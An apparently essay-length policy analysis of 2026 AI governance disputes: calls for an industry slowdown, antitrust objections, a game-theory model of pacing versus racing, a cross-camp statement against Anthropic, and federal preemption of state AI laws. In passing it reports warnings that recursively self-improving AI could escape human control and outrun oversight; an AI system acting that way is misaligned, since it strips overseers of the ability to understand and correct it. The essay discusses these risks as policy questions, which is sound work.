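Altman and Musk endorsed the call within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it more cautiously, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

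Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks told them to stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel" and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause. Sacks also questioned METR's independence.

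Trump, speaking in Ireland on 13 September, blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen". The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed with Sacks that the companies could slow down without Congress. Johnson rejected an emergency halt but said he would bring the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", and he proposed a summit with the heads of the laboratories. Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but on little else (Basu 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called a meeting of his members. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI let the government review its models. Sanders and Casar had already proposed their ban.

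By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company was then called, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. They relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's about not waiting. They claimed that a slowdown could harm people who pay for these services, Scripps News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

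On 29 September the companies signed Trump's accord on self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord included some of what Amodei wanted from companies but not the antitrust protection.

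### How the camps read it

Accelerationists thought that Sacks had exposed a bluff, as in Bolt's (2026) article for the conservative site Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Some of the industry's critics on the left were also suspicious of the request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. When AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The MisAnthropic Statement later repeated the accusation of regulatory capture.

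Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but does not trust Amodei to manage it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's sale of shares. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that those supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf and Sacks both distrust Anthropic's motives, but Karpf concludes that the government should regulate the company, while Sacks concludes that it should not.

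The safety movement took the warnings literally. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argued in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that the threat was real and called for immediate action. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, thought Amodei's proposal was bound to fail. Some populists and Republicans believed the warning. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

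Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", but that doesn't explain why Coxon would give up his shares just before a stock market listing. Coxon's OpenAI equity gave him a small reason to embarrass Anthropic, but his warning covered OpenAI as well.

The timing of Amodei's essay is more ambiguous. He asked for a speed limit when Anthropic was ahead, and a speed limit benefits a leading company more than a disclosure law does because it helps preserve the existing ranking. But the summer's hacking incidents happened during Anthropic's rise, so either growing alarm or having more to protect could have prompted him.

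### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Sacks's reply assumes a company that believed its own warnings would slow down without being asked. A simple game shows when this assumption holds. Two companies each choose either to pace, meaning to slow down enough to check their models, or to race. Each number is the value of a result to one company, with the value to its rival in brackets.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
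|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 3 (3) | 0 (4) |
| Company races | 4 (0) | 1 (1) |

Racing earns a company 4 instead of 3 if its rival paces, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and telling Anthropic to slow down alone amounts to telling it to accept 0.

Now suppose that a company that races can expect to pay an extra cost L in damages, beyond what it would expect to pay if it paced. Racing then earns 4 − L against a rival that paces and 1 − L against one that races. Pacing earns 3 and 0, as before. The comparison comes out the same way in both cases:

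- 3 is greater than 4 − L when L is greater than 1.
- 0 is greater than 1 − L when L is greater than 1.

Once L exceeds 1, each company does better by pacing itself regardless of what its rival does, and neither needs a pact or a waiver. Sacks's position makes sense if L is already that large, as he believes that product liability and customer pressure discipline the companies now. Amodei's position makes sense if L is smaller, because the companies then need either an agreement that holds or a law that adds a penalty.

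The size of L depends on the odds of a disaster and on whether a court could make the company pay. Say one point is worth $50 billion, and racing adds a 5% chance of having to pay for a $300 billion cyberattack, roughly the scale Amodei describes. The expected cost is $15 billion, so L is 0.3 and the company races. If the chance is 25%, the expected cost is $75 billion, so L is 1.5 and the company paces. These odds are invented, but whatever the true odds are, shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Their liability therefore stops growing once the damage exceeds that amount, as it would in the disasters that most worry the safety movement.

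Some evidence supports Sacks. OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, Kahn reported. No rival had agreed to stop with it. Embarrassment, security fears and the prospect of lawsuits can evidently make L exceed 1 for a while. Sacks is also right to worry that an approval process could replace liability. American courts already block many lawsuits over medical devices that federal regulators have approved, and similar protection for AI developers would reduce L. Europe, by contrast, will treat software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so an injured person need not prove that the developer was careless.

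The game so far leaves out concern about the danger. If Amodei believes that racing could kill everyone, he should value racing less. Suppose a company subtracts D from its payoff whenever any company races, including itself. If its rival paces, racing now earns 4 − D, which is worse than the 3 it gets from pacing if D exceeds 1. If its rival races, the danger exists anyway, so racing earns 1 − D, pacing earns 0 − D, and the company still races. A sincere company would therefore pace if it could be sure its rival would, and race if it could not. This fits Amodei's emphasis on evaluators who can verify what each company is doing. It also means that his refusal to slow down unilaterally doesn't prove he is lying, though Sacks implies it does.

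It does put pressure on the companies after September, though. If the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all want to pace AI development and can check on each other, most of the problem should be solved. But on the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Either the companies do not yet trust one another, or they value winning more than their statements suggest.

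Amodei and Sacks also disagree about antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a promise to improve products more slowly closely resembles such an agreement. If the companies expect an agreement to cost them A in lawsuits, pacing together is worth 3 − A, which beats racing together only when A is less than 2. Amodei wants the government to remove that cost. Sacks thinks this is unnecessary because companies that slow down separately have made no agreement.

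Sacks's word "cartel" is harsh but defensible, because the same table could describe two oil producers deciding whether to hold back supply, with the 3 points coming from higher prices. The difference between a safety pact and a conspiracy depends on whether outsiders gain from fewer disasters or lose from worse products, which the companies' own payoffs don't show. An antitrust exemption for sharing test results would be fairly safe by that standard, but one that let companies set each other's release dates would be much easier to abuse. It is also unclear how much of an exemption they need. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

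A law that set the pace would make a pact unnecessary. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejected a pause. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of the month Altman and Brockman also wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, but by then it was publicly asking for more restraint than that bill contained.

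### Evidence that would settle the charge

The consumers' lawsuit may provide the best available evidence of Amodei's motives. If it survives long enough, the companies could have to hand over internal messages about their lobbying. Messages about how much a rule would cost competitors would support Sacks, while messages about danger, written by people who did not expect outsiders to read them, would support Anthropic.

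Anthropic's history somewhat weakens the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, before the company existed, and he asked the Senate for regulation in 2023, when it was much smaller. Commercial advantage in 2026 can't have caused those views, though it may have made them easier to keep. He also says Anthropic has given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, for its mission. Evaluators inside the company could check that claim by publishing how long Anthropic held back finished models and how far ahead of its rivals it was at the time.

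Anthropic's position on the details of a speed limit would be the best evidence of whether its warnings are a bid for capture. A limit that applied equally to every company would help keep Anthropic in front. Congress could instead restrict only the developer of the most capable model and let the others catch up. Anthropic could honestly object that such a rule might do less for safety, since the followers would still be racing. But if Anthropic supported the rule, its support would be very hard to explain as capture, because it would lose the lead that Sacks says the warnings are meant to protect.

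## Why opposed camps sign the same statement

Seven weeks after Trump's accord with the AI companies, people who want to stop AI development and people who want to speed it up signed the same statement attacking Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published online on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that over 1,000 people signed within a week. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that Hendrycks, who runs the center, said people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all feel threatened by a company that has come to equate its own power with the public interest.

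On that account, the signers share a principle. They may instead share an interest, or only an opponent, and these three kinds of alliance tend to end differently.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Andreessen's parable about Prohibition comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, whose *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted them because they removed legal competition on Sundays. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them.

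Yandle saw the same pattern in pollution law. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur eastern coal wanted to keep their customers from switching to western coal. An alliance like this can last for decades, as long as its self-interested members keep profiting from the rule. It is most likely to break over details, because members who care whether the rule works may want different details from those who care who profits from it.

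The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more innocent kind of alliance in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People can agree that the law should protect an endangered species even if one believes in duties to nature and another hopes the species will yield a medicine. Judges often agree in this way on who should win a case. Such an agreement can last until a new case in which their theories lead to different answers. Sunstein also noted that people may accept an abstract principle, such as free speech, while disagreeing about what it covers, and can keep agreeing on it until someone has to apply it.

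Two groups need only think that the same company threatens them to become allies, even if they want opposite rules. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together for more than three years and were enemies within a few years of winning. Such an alliance is likely to end when the opponent loses, changes course or stops being the main threat to one of the allies. It is also likely to come under strain whenever somebody asks what to do next.

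### Who signed

The statement's website lists the signers' names and affiliations but not their reasons for signing. The last column below is therefore partly guesswork, based on what people in each camp have argued elsewhere.

| Camp | Some of the signers | What might satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Guillaume Verdon; George Hotz, founder of the computer company tiny corp | Anthropic stops asking for limits on AI |
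| Safety movement | Nate Soares; Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute; Andrea Miotti of ControlAI; Holly Elmore of PauseAI US | Anthropic stops building self-improving AI and backs a law that stops its rivals too |
| AI ethics camp | Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence; Émile Torres | Outsiders can hold Anthropic to account for present harm |
| Populist right | Joe Allen; Tim Estes, chairman of Alliance for a Better Future | For Allen, nobody builds a machine greater than the human mind; for Estes, companies protect children |
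| Open-source advocates | Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face; Joseph Jacks of the investment firm OSS Capital | Anthropic releases open models, or stops seeking limits on other people's |
| Authors | Joanne Harris; Chuck Wendig; Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild | Anthropic asks permission to use books and pays for them |

Estes's signature doesn't show which camp Alliance for a Better Future belongs to, because accelerationists signed too. Some signers have no obvious camp, including three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

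The safety advocates gave the fullest explanation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" because its executives publicly warn about self-improving AI but present it to investors as a competitive advantage. Aguirre wants the company to stop its work on self-improving AI and "push for binding legislation that requires their competitors to do the same".

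In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting on LessWrong as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But he is sure that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He thinks Amodei is failing to do this by playing down the danger. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei talked about Coxon's resignation, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He had previously put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%.

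Soares therefore objects that Anthropic says too little about the danger, while Verdon presumably thinks it says too much. Verdon started e/acc to mock the movement that Soares belongs to, and he would hardly oppose a faster route to self-improving machines on principle. Torres, who signed alongside them as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", regards accelerationists and safety advocates as two branches of the same dangerous project.

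The open-source advocates have a more practical grievance. Anthropic did not sign the July 2026 industry letter, organised by Nvidia, that defended open models and distillation. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first either but did so within days, according to Techdirt's Mike Masnick, leaving Anthropic the only one of the three leading laboratories that had not. Masnick argued that Anthropic claimed to oppose a ban on open models while seeking to ban whatever made them good. In August, Bokhari (2026) made a similar complaint from the right in The American Conservative. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* faulted the company for refusing to embrace openness and competition.

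Authors have an older dispute with AI companies over the use of their books. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by writers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The statement doesn't mention copyright, so authors who signed because of the books had to endorse a different accusation.

A few signers could profit from damage to Anthropic's reputation. Hugging Face hosts open models, Hotz's company sells computers to run them on, and Igor Babuschkin, another signer, co-founded the rival laboratory xAI. Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023, for a salary of one dollar. But the statement doesn't protect signers from competition, as the law that closed competitors' shops did for Yandle's bootleggers. The commercial motive seems too small to explain much, and most of the professors, novelists and campaigners on the list don't have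 one.

### Reading the text clause by clause

The signers begin by noting that Anthropic warns recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) "could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build it first". Because the warning is attributed to Anthropic, people can sign without agreeing with it. Soares can sign because he believes the warning, while an accelerationist who thinks it is nonsense can sign because he considers the company hypocritical.

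Anthropic did issue the warning. In September Amodei wrote that self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Whether the company is racing to build recursive self-improvement depends partly on what counts as recursive. Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to develop each new model, and AI doubles its speed. If the speed-up stays at two, every later model takes 6 months. If each model doubles the speed again, the next models take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, and the infinite series takes a year in total. The Future of Life Institute cites a METR report that put the speed-up at Anthropic at nearly two, which is compatible with either pattern. The institute also cites a 2023 investor presentation that promised an "algorithm for AI self-teaching", but that phrase could describe ordinary training methods in which a model criticises its own answers.

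Anthropic's filing for its share sale is better evidence. In it the company disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of its code, and that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon wrote when he resigned that Anthropic's staff were "locked in a race to get there first". He added that they believe no rival would act as responsibly, so they have the best chance of building such a system safely. The statement's charge is mostly accurate, but it omits this reason, and a reader who knew only the statement would take the motive to be greed or ambition.

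The next accusation, that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", is plainly true. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's president, Daniela Amodei, praising its "safety-first" culture on stage at the Nasdaq hours before trading began. But companies advertise sincere beliefs as readily as insincere ones, so this is little evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere. The prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is an unusual way to court investors, although companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

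The signers add that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They mean the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company had promised since 2023 to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the new policy allows Anthropic to release a model it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. A spokeswoman told *Time* that the political environment had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, while discussion of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

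"Weakened" is therefore correct, but "quietly" is not, because Anthropic published the new policy with a "frontier safety roadmap", promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and gave an interview about the change. Its defenders can argue that a company that paused alone would fall behind and hardly reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* replies by describing a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Both arguments can be right, because this cycle is to be expected if each company reasons as Anthropic did.

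The Center for AI Safety thought Anthropic's old pledges were worth keeping. Heidy Khlaaf, an ethics researcher at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power, objected to dropping them for nearly the opposite reason. She said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". In her view, the policy had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as chatbots' everyday errors. An accelerationist should, if anything, have welcomed the change.

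In June, Anthropic covertly limited how far customers could use its new model, Claude Fable 5, for AI research. It reversed the policy the day after release, when developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026) reported the reversal in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. A safety advocate might see such a limit as a way to slow self-improving AI, while an outside developer might suspect that Anthropic wanted to keep that power for itself.

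### Two meanings of "self-serving regulation"

The signers' reasons conflict most over the claim that Anthropic has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Accelerationists and open-source advocates would naturally take it to mean regulatory capture, in which Anthropic seeks strict rules that shut out its rivals. The organisers instead mean that Anthropic has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, as they alleged when they launched the statement with the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

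The organisers have the better evidence, including Anthropic's requests to soften SB 1047. Mikhail Samin, a signer who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, goes further and writes that Anthropic's Jack Clark and OpenAI's lobbyists tell officials much the same thing about existential risk. Outsiders can't easily check this because the conversations are private. The companies do sometimes disagree on bills, as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* shows for a Massachusetts proposal on independent evaluators.

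In October 2026 somebody leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, judged it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that people who circulate a bill show what they are willing to settle for. This seems right, because Congress tends to bargain a bill down from its first draft, so a company is unlikely to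 win strong demands that it leaves out.

The other reading, the capture theory, has less support because the state bills that Anthropic backed mostly spared small companies, though Anthropic's position on open models is evidence for it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the theory outright. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to companies, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The survey is a good reply to the claim that companies invented the danger, but it doesn't show whether a company that believes in the danger also drafts bills to suit itself.

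At least one signer must have had the organisers' reading in mind. In September, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) described a wave of accusations that people who warn about AI were helping OpenAI and Anthropic entrench their power, and argued that industry insiders were spreading these accusations. Two months later, Johnston signed the statement, which those insiders could also quote with approval.

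Both groups can sign a statement that uses the word "self-serving" because Anthropic can benefit from either a weak law or one that excludes competitors. A draft accusing the company of weakening safety bills would have been clearer, but Verdon could hardly have signed it, since he wants those bills weakened. The signers agree on an abstraction, in Sunstein's sense, and would disagree as soon as they had to judge an actual bill.

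In the final sentence, the signatories ask people to "reject" Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Almost anyone can object to a company amassing power. Torres may take "the greater good" to mean effective altruism, while accelerationists may take it to mean central planning. Rejecting the attempt doesn't require anyone to do anything in particular. The Future of Life Institute's announcement quotes a different sentence, about the need to "curb Anthropic's political influence", which would have required someone to say how. That sentence is missing from the published text and may come from an earlier draft.

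The signers agree little on a remedy. If Anthropic stopped work on self-improving AI and lobbied for a law requiring its rivals to stop too, Aguirre would get what he asks for, but Verdon would face a worse opponent. If it let anyone download Claude, Wolf might be delighted, but Soares would be appalled. The signers mainly share an opponent and a thin principle against hypocrisy. A principle against concentrated power would also have applied to OpenAI and Google, but the preamble mentions Anthropic's rivals only in passing and singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company.

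### The case against signing

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company by telling Nolan that it has tried to start "a race to the top on safety". Anthropic hopes that by succeeding commercially while taking care, it will make rivals compete on safety too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also came to publish safety plans, which is some evidence for this approach. But rivals can also copy Anthropic's decision to give up a unilateral pause.

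It is also strange to single out Anthropic, which does best on its critics' own measure. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, and in 2025 Anthropic came first with a C+. Tegmark could answer that the safest company is still not safe enough. Mowshowitz roughly agrees, writing that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic looks good to people who believe careful work will solve alignment and grim to people who think alignment is much harder than that. On this view, whether a worried person should sign depends less on Anthropic's conduct than on how hard alignment is.

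Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is consistent with the C+, because the danger a company poses depends on how capable its systems are as well as how careful it is. The most careful company may still be the most dangerous if it is far enough ahead. But if the statement drives engineers and customers from Anthropic to a less careful company that soon catches up, the signers will have made things worse by their own standards.

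Safety advocates also take a political risk by signing. An accelerationist can now quote the head of the Center for AI Safety to support the claim that Anthropic lobbies for self-serving rules, and can use the quotation against any bill Anthropic supports, including one Soares would like. Hendrycks might reply that letting Anthropic speak for the movement is riskier, since legislators who believe the safety company is satisfied with a weak bill will see no need for a strong one. The leaked draft makes this reply stronger than it would have been in the summer.

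Critics could also say less. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's earliest investors, has publicly worried that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reposts part of a New York Times article in which he distanced himself somewhat from the company and said that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety".

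*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of the share sale. Anthropic still raised a record sum of more than $81 billion. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close that day but had fallen back towards $1 trillion by 28 November. Too many other things affect share prices to attribute this fall to the statement.

### Two appeals that asked for a rule

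The Future of Life Institute had already brought left and right together with its Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that people could build it safely and control it, and until the public firmly supported building it. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, over 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice all signed, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not.

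This is much closer to Sunstein's endangered species example. Hinton fears losing control of superintelligence, while Bannon also fears the people who would own it, and both can support the same ban without settling which worry matters more. Their agreement should last until one of the conditions for lifting the ban is met. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, many safety advocates would have no further objection, but someone who shares Allen's religious view would still have to oppose it. That agreement among scientists is distant enough that the difference has not hurt the coalition so far.

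The prohibition's wording was a more immediate problem. Dean Ball complained at the time that nobody could turn it into policy. He argued that somebody would have to build and test superintelligence to show that it was safe, so the ban might end up giving a world body a monopoly on it. Supporters can answer that researchers could first learn a lot from weaker systems. Still, Ball identified a real gap, because the signers had not agreed on who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

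The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 was broader. It repeated the call for a prohibition and added demands for human control over AI, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and families, individual liberty and legal accountability for companies. Bannon and Rice signed again, along with labour unions and religious organisations. A longer list of demands gives each ally its own reason to sign, such as jobs for a union or the protection of children for a church, but also more to disagree with once somebody drafts a law.

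Neither document offered much to an accelerationist. The organisers of the November statement could recruit Verdon and Hotz because they left out any rule that either man would have to obey. Four months earlier, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, there had been two separate letters, one defending open models and the other asking for control over the pace of AI development. Supporters of the two causes could sign the November statement together because it didn't address open models or the pace of development.

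The alliance behind the prohibition has lasted at least a year. In autumn 2026 the Future of Life Institute's newsletter "What do Bernie and Bannon agree on?" reported on a Pro-Human Assembly the institute had held in Washington. This fits Sunstein's prediction, though an organisation that pays for the meetings can sustain an alliance for a while whatever its members believe. The Sanders and Casar bill was a harder test because it turned the general idea of a ban into detailed legislation, and the Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse it. It is too early to know whether the MisAnthropic coalition will last as long, but its members have not announced a shared policy that could keep them allied if Anthropic fell behind its rivals.

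### Shared premises, opposite aims

Ball described the reverse of these alliances in May 2026, when he said that anti-AI leftists and hard-core accelerationists both deny that AI is transformative. They agree about the facts but want opposite things. A leftist who thinks chatbots are fancy autocomplete concludes that the industry is a swindle and should not get land, electricity or copyrighted books. An accelerationist who thinks AI is ordinary software concludes that it needs no special rules. Both would dismiss a law on catastrophic risk, the leftist because it distracts from real harm and the accelerationist because it burdens companies for no reason, but they would vote opposite ways on a data centre.

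The remark fits only some accelerationists. Andreessen expects AI to save the world, but he compares it to a toaster when he discusses its dangers. He thinks it will change a great deal without acting on its own. The remark doesn't fit Verdon at all, since he expects machines to succeed humans as the carriers of intelligence. On that question he is closer to Soares than to most of the open-source advocates who signed the statement with them. He and Soares both expect AI to surpass people, but Soares wants a law to prevent it.

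## The fight over overriding state AI laws

In 2025, members of Congress had to vote on a Republican proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Its opponents formed a blocking coalition, meaning they united to stop the proposal without agreeing on what should replace it. They won in July and again in December of that year, but by December 2026 Congress still had not passed a federal law on frontier AI.

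### The moratorium in the budget bill

House Republicans added the moratorium to President Trump's budget bill in May 2025. For ten years it would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The House passed the bill by a single vote. A Republican who disliked the moratorium would have had to defeat the party's tax cuts to stop it, because both were in the same bill. Greene had not known the moratorium was there.

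Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes but excludes anything without a real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband money. States that enforced their AI laws would not get a share.

The opponents gave very different reasons. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected on states' rights grounds that Congress was about to erase laws their legislatures had passed. Child-safety groups feared losing rules such as the one Angela Paxton was defending in Texas. Marsha Blackburn didn't want Congress to undo a law that her state, Tennessee, had passed in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, wanted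 states to still be able to limit how employers use AI to manage workers. The safety movement worried about the length of the ban. Dario Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that in ten years "all bets are off". He wanted a federal transparency rule, which could replace state laws.

Several of these people objected mainly to losing a particular law, so an exemption might have satisfied them. Cruz tried this with Blackburn on 29 June. They agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to spare state laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have used that condition to challenge the exempted laws in court, since almost any law imposes some burden. Blackburn withdrew from the agreement the next day, saying that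 Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before it stopped states from protecting people.

Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Senators disliked preemption less than the margin suggests. Once the ban was certain to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn later drafted an AI bill with the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos" in its title, so she evidently did not object to national rules as such.

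### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on 19 November that Republicans were circulating language to block state enforcement. They hoped to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. As with the budget, members who objected to preemption would have to oppose a much larger bill. But the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could insist on leaving preemption out.

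In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht described a coalition against preemption that ranged from Steve Bannon to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. He thought its members had an easy campaign message, because an advertisement could pair a story of harm to a child with a politician's vote against the state law meant to prevent it. Defenders of preemption would have to explain which laws they were overriding and why. One person behind a new safety super PAC compared a vote for preemption to a vote for the Iraq War.

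A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked during the talks. Leicht read it mainly as a threat to make Congress act, since lawmakers content with state laws could otherwise wait. He judged that the threat had worked "fairly well", but Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, and Trump signed an order on 11 December.

The signed order required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to any money in a federal broadband programme that was not needed for building networks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was to explain when federal law already overrides state AI rules. Trump's advisers were to draft a national law, but it could not override state laws on child safety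 or on states' own purchases of AI. Those exemptions addressed some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium.

California had the most to lose, having enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). But a president can't void a state's law by executive order, as Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out within days. State law gives way when it conflicts with federal law, and Congress had passed no general law on AI.

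The FTC tried to get around this problem in July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Under the theory in Trump's order, a state that makes developers alter truthful answers forces them to deceive customers, which federal law already forbids. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

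Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before a court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. The suits may only partly explain the change, because Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it and the legislature had already postponed it once. But six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them not to do.

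### From a White House framework to a federal floor

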